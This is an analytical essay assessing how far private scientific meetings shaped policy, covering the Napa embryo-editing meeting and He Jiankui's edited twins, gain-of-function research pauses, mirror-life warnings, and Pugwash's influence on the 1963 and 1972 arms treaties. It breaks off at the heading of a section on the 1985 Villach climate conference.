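
CRISPR-Cas9, introduced in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen point and is cheap enough for most biology laboratories. A child born from an edited early embryo may pass the change on to later generations. Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the technique's inventors, organised a one-day meeting on the subject in Napa, California, on 24 January 2015. In *Jennifer Doudna Interview on CRISPR, Human Gene Editing* (2015), she said that she and her colleagues had ethical concerns because the tool was so simple and already so widely used. The attendees included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar.

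The participants met behind closed doors and published their conclusions in *Science* that March. In *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification*, Baltimore, Berg and colleagues (2015) strongly discouraged anyone from using edited embryos to start a pregnancy while scientists and the public discussed the matter. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos, and they proposed an international meeting. Two of the 18 signatories, George Church and Martin Jinek, had not been at Napa, according to a news item reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group critical of heritable editing.

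The American, British and Chinese science academies hosted the international meeting in Washington that December. *IGI Bioethics Forum Addresses Concerns About CRISPR Research*, a page from the Innovative Genomics Institute, which organised Napa, credits the *Science* article with leading to it. The claim is an organiser's, but it is believable because the article had asked for such a meeting and Baltimore chaired it. The summit's organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for reproduction until the safety problems had been solved and there was broad agreement in society, and that the question should be reviewed regularly. In October, a UNESCO bioethics committee had taken a stricter position, rejecting any change that descendants would inherit and saying it would endanger human dignity and "renew eugenics" (UN News, 2015).

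Neither statement was binding. The only binding rule that year came from the US Congress, which in December 2015 barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial with heritably modified embryos. Congress has repeated the ban in later spending laws. The Napa meeting may have helped bring the subject to Congress's attention, since Doudna testified to a House committee in June, at about the time that House appropriators added the ban to a spending bill. But Chinese researchers had published the first gene-editing experiments on human embryos in April, which could have alarmed legislators on their own, and Congress went further than the Napa group had asked.

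In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A third edited child was born in 2019. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5 to make the children resistant to HIV. The fathers carried the virus, but fertility clinics could already safely prevent them from passing it on, so the editing exposed the children to risk for very little medical benefit.

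Several American scientists knew at least part of He Jiankui's plan, but none of them raised a public alarm. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He's doctorate, worked on the project and said he had been present when parents gave consent. At Stanford, He told Stephen Quake, his former postdoctoral supervisor, about it. He also told Matthew Porteus, who had served on the US National Academies committee that produced a 2017 report on human genome editing. Porteus later said that he had sharply criticised the idea. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, had long conversations with He and suspected where the work was heading. Mark DeWitt of Berkeley advised against it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018 and wrote back disapprovingly.

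Some of these men believed that He Jiankui had ethical approval, which a Chinese court later found he had forged. Some thought they had talked him out of the experiment. They also had no obvious place to report him, because the Napa group and the summit had stated a norm without naming anyone to receive complaints.

The meetings may even have encouraged He Jiankui. In January 2017 he attended a small gathering on the ethics of gene editing that Doudna and Hurlbut held at Berkeley. By his own account, he was impressed by a remark there that one or two daring scientists often make the breakthroughs. He also cited the National Academies' 2017 report, which said that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight. He read the report poorly and did not meet its conditions, but an ambitious researcher can more easily find encouragement in a conditional "not yet" than in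 a "no".

China's government acted after the scandal. Its 2003 guidelines already forbade clinics to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction, but they carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 the court convicted He of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. A criminal law amendment in force since March 2021 makes implanting an edited embryo a crime, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. This is a level 4 outcome, but He's experiment caused it. Nothing suggests that Chinese legislators would have acted in 2020 because of the 2015 statements alone.

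The World Health Organization (WHO) also set up an expert committee after the announcement. The committee called clinical use irresponsible for the time being, but the Center for Genetics and Society's *WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing* asked why it would not then endorse a moratorium. Scientists were also divided over a moratorium. Berg joined a call for an international one in 2019, but Baltimore did not. Many countries did not need a new agreement. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine had already prohibited heritable changes, and a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos.

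The legal barriers in China and the United States remained in place at the start of 2026, but the voluntary norm had weakened. Two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, said in 2025 that they meant to develop embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million from backers including the technology executives Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong. Three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy responded to the commercial interest by calling for a ten-year moratorium, ten years after researchers in the field had been asked to hold back.

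### The Cambridge Working Group and the accidents of 2014

Some virologists alter pathogens to learn how they might become more dangerous. This is one kind of gain-of-function research, which the U.S. Government (2014) described as research that improves a pathogen's ability to cause disease. It became controversial in 2011, when two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers voluntarily halted such work for about a year, then resumed it.

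The next dispute followed three safety lapses at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. On 1 July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Ten days later the CDC admitted sending out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

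The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and 17 other experts met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and issued a statement on 14 July. The Cambridge Working Group (2014) began by citing the summer's accidents and warned that an accident with a newly created pandemic pathogen would be far more serious. According to CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*, the group said that laboratory accidents happened more than twice a week in the United States. It wanted scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits, and it suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point.

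On 17 October, the White House announced a pause in funding for new gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to minutes of the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB, 2014). It also announced a "deliberative process" to weigh the risks and benefits. Officials asked researchers who already had grants to stop such work voluntarily.

The accidents explain the timing of the pause better than the meeting does. Critics had attacked the ferret experiments for almost three years without getting a funding halt, and the White House itself presented the pause as part of its response to the biosafety incidents. But none of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. If the government had been reacting only to misplaced smallpox and live anthrax, it would have just tightened inventories and inspections, which it also did. The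 critics' influence explains why it stopped a particular class of flu and coronavirus studies and commissioned a risk-benefit assessment, since they had proposed almost exactly that.

This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts, with a finished proposal ready when a policy window opened. It is weaker evidence that the July meeting mattered, because officials could have read the main argument in what Lipsitch and a colleague had published that May. The evidence for the meeting's influence is graded "plausible". The pause deserves level 4 for new federal grants, for the same reasons as the 1976 guidelines, and level 3 for the voluntary part.

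The group was also less united than its list of signatures suggested. In a comment in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), two signatories wrote that they had never supported a moratorium. One of them had also signed the statement of a rival group, Scientists for Science, because both statements called for discussion. Other virologists complained that the government had stopped the work first and planned to debate it afterwards.

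The pause lasted until December 2017, though NIH exempted some projects. The government then replaced it with case-by-case review, under which it approved new funding for the laboratories that had done the ferret experiments. The working group got the assessment it had asked for, but afterward the experiments it most disliked could resume.

US policy has since become much stricter, for reasons that have little to do with Cambridge. The COVID-19 pandemic made the origin of the virus a partisan issue, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bars federal funding for research on any biological agent that could seriously harm society if the research seeks, or runs a substantial risk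 of, any of seven results, such as making the agent easier to transmit or reviving an extinct one. An independent board is to review borderline proposals, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Privately funded work remains legal, as it was under NIH's 1976 guidelines.

Lipsitch thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same report counted 40 projects suspended since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some supporters of tighter regulation worried about the policy's vague wording. The policy calls funding for dangerous research "prohibited", but a footnote says that potential benefits for medical countermeasures should be weighed against the harm.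 The American Society for Microbiology objected more broadly that ending such work would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life uses almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars, as WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* explains. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. No such organism exists, but Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*,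 published by the research organisation RAND, thought scientists might be able to make one 10 to 30 years from then.

Warnings about mirror life are decades old. In *Opening remarks* to a US National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) cited a 1992 letter in *Science* warning that such life would be inherently immune to attack from ordinary life, and a 2010 article in *Wired* with a similar warning. Governments took no notice of either. In 2024 a private working group of biologists, immunologists, ecologists and security experts studied the question in detail. That December, 38 scientists published the group's conclusions in *Science*, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders should make clear they would not pay for such work.

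Some of the 38, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had wanted to build a mirror cell. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also noted that people who had pursued the goal now opposed it. This is better evidence for Haas's theory than Baltimore's change of mind about the NIH guidelines, because Adamala and her colleagues gave up their own research goal when their view of the facts changed.

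A new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, took the warning to a wider audience. In June 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a two-day conference, whose proceedings appeared that September as *Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025). In its own account, the institute quoted the chair of its ethics committee as saying that "research to create mirror life should not be pursued". The University of Manchester held the next conference in September. Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025) described it as a gathering of scientists, engineers and policymakers. The US National Academies held their workshop the same month at the fund's request. Founders Pledge, one of the fund's donors, lists a further summit in Singapore in September 2026 on its page *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*.

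These meetings were not fully independent of one another, so counting them as separate endorsements would count the same network several times. Yasmine Belkaid, the president of the Institut Pasteur, was an author of the *Science* warning, as were professors at Manchester and the National University of Singapore. Even the RAND guide, which RAND funded itself, was co-written by one of the warning's 38 authors.

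The National Academies workshop did bring out disagreement. According to its proceedings, speakers said that natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism, that much about the subject was uncertain, and that it was premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. One called for research to narrow the gap between experts' estimates of the danger. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who also co-wrote the warning, sees more agreement. BBC Science Focus quoted him as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea.

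Official bodies responded quickly for this subject. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. A brief by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, hosted by UNU, called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. The fund's list of its own successes, in *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), adds a British government commitment to work on identifying and reducing the risks, and a joint statement by an American and a Chinese non-governmental organisation that such organisms should never be created. An organiser compiled that list, but the items on it are public documents and amount to level 2.

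The July 2026 US policy goes further. The first of its seven forbidden results is "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent", which a footnote defines to include "creation of mirror organisms". This ban is a binding condition of federal funding, or level 4 within the same limits as before. No government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, according to Huxiu, and the US policy leaves private laboratories free to pursue it.

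The footnote is the best evidence that the 2024 group changed policy. The president's order of May 2025 contained the same seven results but did not mention mirror organisms, so somebody added the organisms during the 14 months in which the group's members were campaigning. No accident could have prompted the addition, because no mirror organism exists yet, and older warnings had been in print for decades without effect. Without a drafting record that shows who proposed the words, the grade stays at plausible, near the top of that range. The group's paper and campaign deserve as much credit as its private discussions, although the would-be builders of mirror organisms probably changed their minds in those discussions.

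### The Spirit of Asilomar

In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, about 300 invited people met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". To get a broader group than in 1975, the organisers invited social scientists, artists, journalists and campaigners as well as biologists. The subjects were also broader, and included pathogen research, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms.

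Participants at the conference wrote separate statements, called entreaties, and signed the ones they liked, instead of trying to agree on one text. This let a large and varied group publish without bargaining over every line, but officials received no single recommendation from the whole meeting. Unlike in 1975, no agency was waiting to adopt the result.

The most specific entreaty concerned mirror life. Its signatories said, as quoted in *The Biologist*, that nobody should create it "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The *Science* paper had taken the same position ten weeks earlier, and one of its authors, Drew Endy of Stanford, helped to organise the conference. The entreaty therefore added signatures to an existing proposal. The US government restricted mirror organisms the following year, but it could have taken the idea from the *Science*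 paper, the Paris conference or any of several other sources. There is no sign that the Asilomar text had a separate influence, and no government is known to have adopted any of the other entreaties. The meeting rates level 1.

Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of genetic engineering, objected that the 2025 conference was as closed as the first and less willing to challenge the technology, since nobody suggested a moratorium as scientists had in the 1970s. The mirror life entreaty is an exception, because it calls for a halt until research proves mirror life safe, which is effectively a moratorium. Inf'OGM's criticism is fair for technologies that companies already sell.

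### Why mirror life was easier

Almost nobody loses anything today from a ban on mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment observed that mirror bacteria seem to lack substantial benefits, unlike nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage. No patient is waiting for a treatment based on mirror bacteria, and no company has a product that a ban would threaten. The scientists who gave up the goal of making them could continue related work, because their proposal did not restrict research on mirror molecules. These molecules may make useful drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly.

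Embryo editing was different from the start, because in 2015 any competent laboratory could buy the tools and fertility clinics had the embryos. Some couples who carry a serious genetic disease would like to use the technique, and investors expect others to pay for it. Pathogen research fell between the two. Few people would profit from it directly, but scientists at established laboratories depended on the grants and believed their results helped prepare for pandemics.

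The type of disagreement mattered as well. Disagreements about mirror bacteria are mostly about facts, such as whether an immune system could fight one off, and specialists can make progress on those. Some objections to embryo editing would remain even if the data showed it was perfectly safe. The UNESCO committee objected to heritable changes on grounds of equal dignity, and biologists have no special authority to settle that question. The Washington summit acknowledged the problem by making broad social agreement a condition, but it had no way to find out whether society agreed.

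With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of timing from the effect of the research's expected benefits. Scientists might have agreed just as readily on mirror life if they had been a year from building it, but by then more grants and careers would probably have depended on the work. Nobody who wants to defy the agreement has tested it yet, and He Jiankui's case shows that a norm can fail when only one small team breaks it.

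Restraint on mirror-life research may be tested well before anyone can build a whole mirror cell. The machinery for making large mirror proteins, for example, could help drug companies but would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror bacterium. Speakers at a 2026 meeting in Geneva stressed that current work includes molecules with promising uses in medicine and manufacturing, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Slides for the National Academies suggested limiting some enabling technologies and monitoring purchases of mirror DNA, which would affect current research. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told The Biologist he was disappointed that major scientific institutions had not imposed even an immediate moratorium.

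## Did private talks between Cold War scientists produce arms control treaties?

Physicists who worried about nuclear weapons in the 1950s could not begin by halting their own experiments, as biologists worried about gene splicing or mirror bacteria could, because governments owned the weapons. Some of them tried to reach the governments on both sides of the Cold War through the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings between scientists from East and West that began in 1957. Admirers credit Pugwash with two treaties. The talks had little visible effect on the terms of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They probably helped to change Soviet minds before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, though Soviet leaders might have signed it anyway.

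### Who met at Pugwash

On 9 July 1955 in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which he, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists had signed. It asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to "assemble in conference" to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, held such a conference in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, according to Kraft and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020). Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman with a lodge there, paid for the meeting.

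A small committee chose the guests for later conferences. It applied the Chatham House Rule and set aside private rooms for impromptu conversations. Participants attended as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", in the words of Joseph Rotblat, the British-based physicist who ran the organisation from 1959 to 1973.

This was only partly true of the Soviet participants. Their government selected them, briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards. Some leading ones, such as Aleksandr Topchiev and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat and other Western founders were outsiders whom their own governments distrusted, so they relied on better-connected colleagues. That changed in the early 1960s, when Washington and London began to see the conferences as a useful channel. Participants came to include Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, who became President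 Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Some meetings were therefore Track II talks, while others were closer to Track 1.5.

Soviet scientists had less freedom than American scientists to disagree with their government, but they could reach its leaders more easily. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose 1999 book *Unarmed Forces* is the main study of Pugwash's influence in Moscow, called this the "paradox of state strength". If Pugwash changed a government's policy, it probably did so in Moscow, where historians have the least access to records.

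The historian Paul Rubinson reviewed the literature on Pugwash for the Urban Institute, an American research organisation. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which funded the review, thought it made a "fairly strong case" that Pugwash had influenced national and international politics. For both treaties, Rubinson cited people closely involved in the negotiations who gave Pugwash credit. Their accounts are better evidence than those of the organisers, who had an interest in promoting their conferences. But Open Philanthropy noted that a literature review does not examine any one case in great detail.

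### The black boxes and the 1963 test ban

By the late 1950s many people feared radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, which put the United States under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The two countries and Britain then sent scientists to Geneva to work out how to police a ban. These scientists were official delegates, unlike the participants at Pugwash.

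Underground tests were the hardest to police because seismic instruments outside the Soviet Union could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet officials said the West wanted inspections in order to spy. The two sides argued for years over how many inspections to allow annually. The figures below come from Jacobson and Stein's history of the negotiations, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), with additions from Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* and The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

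| Date | Inspections the Soviet Union would accept | Inspections the United States wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| November 1961 | None | 12 or more |
| November 1962 | None | 8 to 10 |
| December 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| Early 1963 | 3 | 7 |

In September 1962, at the tenth Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists published a proposal for sealed, automatic seismic stations, which people soon called "black boxes". The Federation of American Scientists described the plan as placing unmanned recorders in areas with many earthquakes, under some form of international control. Instruments close to a tremor would give a clearer record than distant ones, and the seal would make the record harder for the host country to falsify. Inspectors would not need to visit the site of a tremor that the boxes identified as an earthquake. The scientists concluded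 that an international commission would "need to request very few on-site inspections".

The Soviet government took up the idea within three months. On 3 December it proposed the boxes at the Geneva disarmament talks, and a week later it named three sites and agreed that foreigners could help deliver and replace the equipment. In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev attributed the boxes to English scientists at the recent Pugwash meeting. Kennedy replied that he understood Soviet scientists had introduced the idea. Both leaders thus traced the proposal to Pugwash. This is a level 2 outcome, and the link is documented.

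The Soviet signatories may have been presenting an idea their government already favoured. Moscow briefed its delegates, and a proposal from private scientists would let it test the American reaction without making an offer. If so, the conference conveyed the idea to the Americans but did not originate it.

The boxes did not settle the dispute over inspections. The Soviet government argued that the boxes made inspections unnecessary, while Western governments thought they would only reduce the number of inspections needed. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that only a very large number of boxes would make a real difference and that someone might interfere with them, as The Press' *A-Test Ban* (1962) reported. Kennedy pointed out to Khrushchev that the three American signatories were not seismologists and had acted as private citizens.

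Private conversations helped to revive the negotiations, but they may also have misled Khrushchev into expecting a deal that Washington was not offering. In October 1962 Wiesner met Fedorov, a Soviet scientist he knew from Pugwash, and said that the United States could lower its demand if Moscow again accepted a small number of inspections. Some American scientists had already suggested privately in London that the West would settle for very few. Khrushchev apparently concluded from these remarks, and from a conversation between two diplomats, that three would be enough. According to the American editor Norman Cousins, Khrushchev said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three on that understanding. Jacobson and Stein found that Wiesner had not meant to suggest such a low figure.

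The evidence does not support the claim that Pugwash supplied the treaty's terms. The treaty, which the three governments signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, allowed underground tests, the only kind the boxes would have monitored. The idea of a partial ban did not come from the London conference either. The United States had suggested one in 1959 and, with Britain, had formally presented a draft at Geneva on 27 August 1962, days before the scientists met.

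Soviet negotiators were still rejecting a partial ban in December 1962, but they accepted one in July 1963. The leading explanation is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. According to Jacobson and Stein, most analysts regarded it as an important cause of the change, and perhaps the most important. The crisis had brought the American and Soviet governments closer to nuclear war than ever before and had worsened the Soviet Union's quarrel with China.

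Public alarm over fallout explains the terms of the treaty better than its timing. The American official Alexander Akalovsky recalled in an interview published by ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' memories, that demonstrators, especially in England, had been demanding an end to atmospheric tests since the 1950s. The treaty banned the tests that spread the most fallout and allowed the rest. Both sides also had less to give up by signing than they would have had a few years earlier. After the huge test series of 1962, they seemed to be losing interest in atmospheric explosions because they had less to learn from them.

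Cousins, another private channel, has a stronger claim than Pugwash to have helped in the final stage of the negotiations. He carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963, according to research by the historian Allen Pietrobon, cited by Kraft and Sachse. Pugwash may have contributed by keeping the test ban under discussion and by introducing people such as Wiesner to their Soviet counterparts. But the one proposal that historians can trace from the conference to the negotiations is not in the treaty. The treaty is a level 4 outcome, but its link to Pugwash is only asserted.

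### Why limit a defence?

The case that Pugwash had influence is stronger for the 1972 treaty, although it depends on a counterintuitive argument against anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists had two reasons for opposing these defenses.

The first argument was that missile defences would intensify the arms race. Suppose a country believes it can deter an attack only if 100 of its warheads would get through. If its rival builds a defence that stops half of them, the country needs 200. Extra warheads were likely to be cheaper than the defence, so both sides would spend more and neither would be safer.

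The second concerned a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 100. The defence is nearly useless against a full attack. But if one side strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's warheads, its defence can stop all of the remaining 100. Each side then has a reason to attack before the other does. (The numbers are illustrative.)

The treaty applied this reasoning by barring each country from defending its whole territory. Each could have two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, and in 1974 they agreed to cut this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

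### How the Soviet position moved

American scientists had concluded on their own that defences would fail against a determined enemy and would speed up the arms race. In talks in 1964 they made this argument to Soviet colleagues and proposed a treaty, according to *Arms Control Physics* by Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part in similar talks in the 1980s. He credited two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government. Artsimovich had also signed the black box proposal.

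There is good evidence that the talks changed some scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation appeared deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who saw him before and after thought the meetings had caused the change. Much of the persuasion happened in smaller gatherings outside the main conferences, such as the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, but that group had grown out of Pugwash. When the conferences began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear strategy.

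Persuading the Soviet government took longer. In June 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, was still defending missile defences to President Johnson at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. At a Pugwash conference that year a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, and the disagreement caught the attention of political leaders in Moscow. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group in December. Formal negotiations began in 1969, and the two governments signed the treaty in May 1972.

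Evangelista argued that the scientists were decisive. They had access to the small group of leaders who made the decision, including Leonid Brezhnev, who had succeeded Khrushchev. The leaders also began to express the American concern about stability while the scientists were advocating it. But there is very little direct evidence that scientists made that case to them. Because the Soviet government was so secretive, the lack of a record is only weak evidence against the claim.

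Soviet leaders could have heard the argument for limiting missile defences elsewhere. American officials made it before and during the negotiations, and some Soviet citizens turned against missile defences after reading American articles and thinking the matter through. But Pugwash had an advantage over these sources, because a trusted colleague could explain over several meetings why limits were good for the Soviet Union. American articles explained why limits were good for the United States, and Soviet leaders had obvious reasons to doubt an American official who told them that limits were good for the Soviet Union.

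A more serious difficulty is that Soviet leaders may not have needed persuading. They wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with the United States. Their missile defence projects had gone badly, and if their technical advisers had told them the system would never work, they had little to lose by giving it up. In that case they would probably have signed whether or not they accepted the argument about stability, and they may have used American terms to make the negotiations easier. But if Soviet leaders still had hopes for the technology, as Evangelista believed, the scientists' advice matters much more, because it is hard to see why else they would have given up the chance to build more defences.

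The surviving evidence does not clearly favour either account. If the two are about equally likely, the chance that Pugwash was necessary is somewhat less than half, since even hopeful leaders might have learned the argument elsewhere. That is still a large effect for a few conferences to have on a treaty between superpowers. The rating is level 4, with a plausible link.

The talks alone were not enough to produce the treaty, which also required years of official negotiation and a secret channel between Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The treaty also had a smaller effect on the arms race than the argument implied. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defence that could stop a full attack. The treaty's main benefit was probably making later agreements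 easier. An accompanying agreement that limited offensive missiles may have mattered more, but Pugwash probably had little to do with that agreement.

Writers choose this case because it looks like a success, so it cannot show how often such talks succeed. Few participants in other dialogues, including today's unofficial US-China talks on AI, could expect the access to leaders that Soviet scientists had.

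### Gorbachev's scientists

The clearest evidence that private scientific talks changed Soviet behaviour comes from the 1980s, mostly from meetings outside Pugwash. In 1981 the American and Soviet science academies began their own dialogue, which von Hippel (2013) described as a way for the American academy to advise its government on opportunities for arms control. The most influential Soviet participant was Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who became close to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985.

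In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground tests and invited the United States to do the same. This revived the old problem of telling explosions from earthquakes. The following month, at a scientific meeting in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that Moscow might let an outside group install seismic instruments on Soviet soil. An American environmental organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, proposed this, but the Soviet foreign ministry found it unacceptable. The Americans then approached the Soviet Academy of Sciences. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, the academy and the council agreed to set up stations around both countries' main test sites. Less than two months later, American seismologists were recording data about 100 kilometres from the Soviet site.

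It is unusually clear that the scientists made a difference here, because the official route had failed before they found another. The project is documented as having begun at the workshop, and it rates level 3 as a voluntary agreement. Von Hippel also thought it had a large political effect by showing, before the two countries signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, that Moscow would accept monitoring inside its borders. That is plausible, but he was not a neutral judge, since he had helped to organise the workshop.

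In August 1983 the Soviet government presented a draft treaty on anti-satellite weapons at the United Nations. Von Hippel wrote that it "owed a good deal" to a model treaty by the American physicists Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried, which a researcher could check by comparing the two texts. It is harder to check his view that Soviet scientists helped persuade Gorbachev not to build space-based defences to match President Reagan's "Star Wars" programme. By his own account, the same scientists had a negligible direct effect on the American debate.

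Pugwash itself had a part in Gorbachev's decision to cut Soviet tank forces. West European analysts had spent several years in its workshops developing the idea that arms cuts should start with offensive weapons such as tanks. They presented it to Gorbachev's advisers at a forum in Moscow in 1987 and later wrote to him about it. In late 1988 he announced that he would remove 5,000 tanks from Soviet forces in Eastern Europe and another 5,000 from the western Soviet Union. Von Hippel thought the analysts had "probably" helped to supply the reasoning, a fair estimate since Gorbachev also had strong economic reasons to shrink his army.

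According to Rubinson's review, as quoted by Open Philanthropy, Gorbachev later told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists, especially Gorbachev's advisers Velikhov and Georgii Arbatov, had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. His account carries more weight than an organiser's memoir because he made the decisions. But he was also complimenting the man who had run Pugwash, and his remark does not separate what the advisers learned at the conferences from what they would have told him anyway.

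### How governments used the meetings

Governments took Pugwash seriously enough to watch it and sometimes steer it. In the early years the Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda and tried to dictate what its delegates said. By the mid-1960s the government had less control over them, but it still followed the discussions, and Evangelista suggested that a KGB officer among the participants could have reported directly to the top leaders. Western governments were suspicious at first, then began sending scientific advisers and defence experts.

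Some Western writers have portrayed scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting tools of Soviet foreign policy, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018). The Pugwash organisers knew they risked being seen this way. Although they badly needed money, they broke with Eaton, their first patron, partly because of his public friendship with Khrushchev. The American branch estimated that it needed $50,000 in 1963, but in most years it had about half that.

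Official interest in the meetings makes it more plausible that ideas from them reached political leaders, but it also makes any match between what scientists said and what governments later did weaker evidence of influence. A government that briefs its delegates may have them float a policy it has already chosen, so that the policy appears at the conference before it appears in official statements. The Pugwash Newsletter (1964) claimed there was "little doubt" that conference discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to keep a minimum nuclear deterrent during disarmament. The organisers may have been right, but the same sequence would have occurred if the Soviet government had used the conference to test its own idea.

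Historians disagree about how much Pugwash achieved. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about the organisation, refer to its "modest impact on world politics". Kraft and Sachse proposed that researchers worry less about narrow influence and consider other signs of importance, such as how long Pugwash has lasted. Its longevity shows that participants and sponsors found the meetings worthwhile, but they could have found them so even if no government changed its policy. Kraft and Sachse did have a practical reason for their proposal, since many of the relevant government files remain classified and Pugwash's leaders preferred to handle sensitive business in person or by telephone. Some of the most important conversations therefore probably left no record.

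## Did small scientific meetings create international climate and ozone policy?

Pugwash scientists were trying to influence governments that already feared nuclear war. In 1985 few governments were worried about global warming, so scientists who wanted a climate policy first had to get officials interested. A conference in Villach, Austria, that October helped them do this. Governments, led by the United States, then created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), partly because they did not want to leave the subject to independent experts. Two workshops on the ozone layer in 1986 influenced a treaty more directly, because governments had arranged them to prepare for negotiations. A 2010 conference on deliberately cooling the planet was not connected to negotiations in this way, and no government is known to have adopted rules from it.

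### Villach, October 1985

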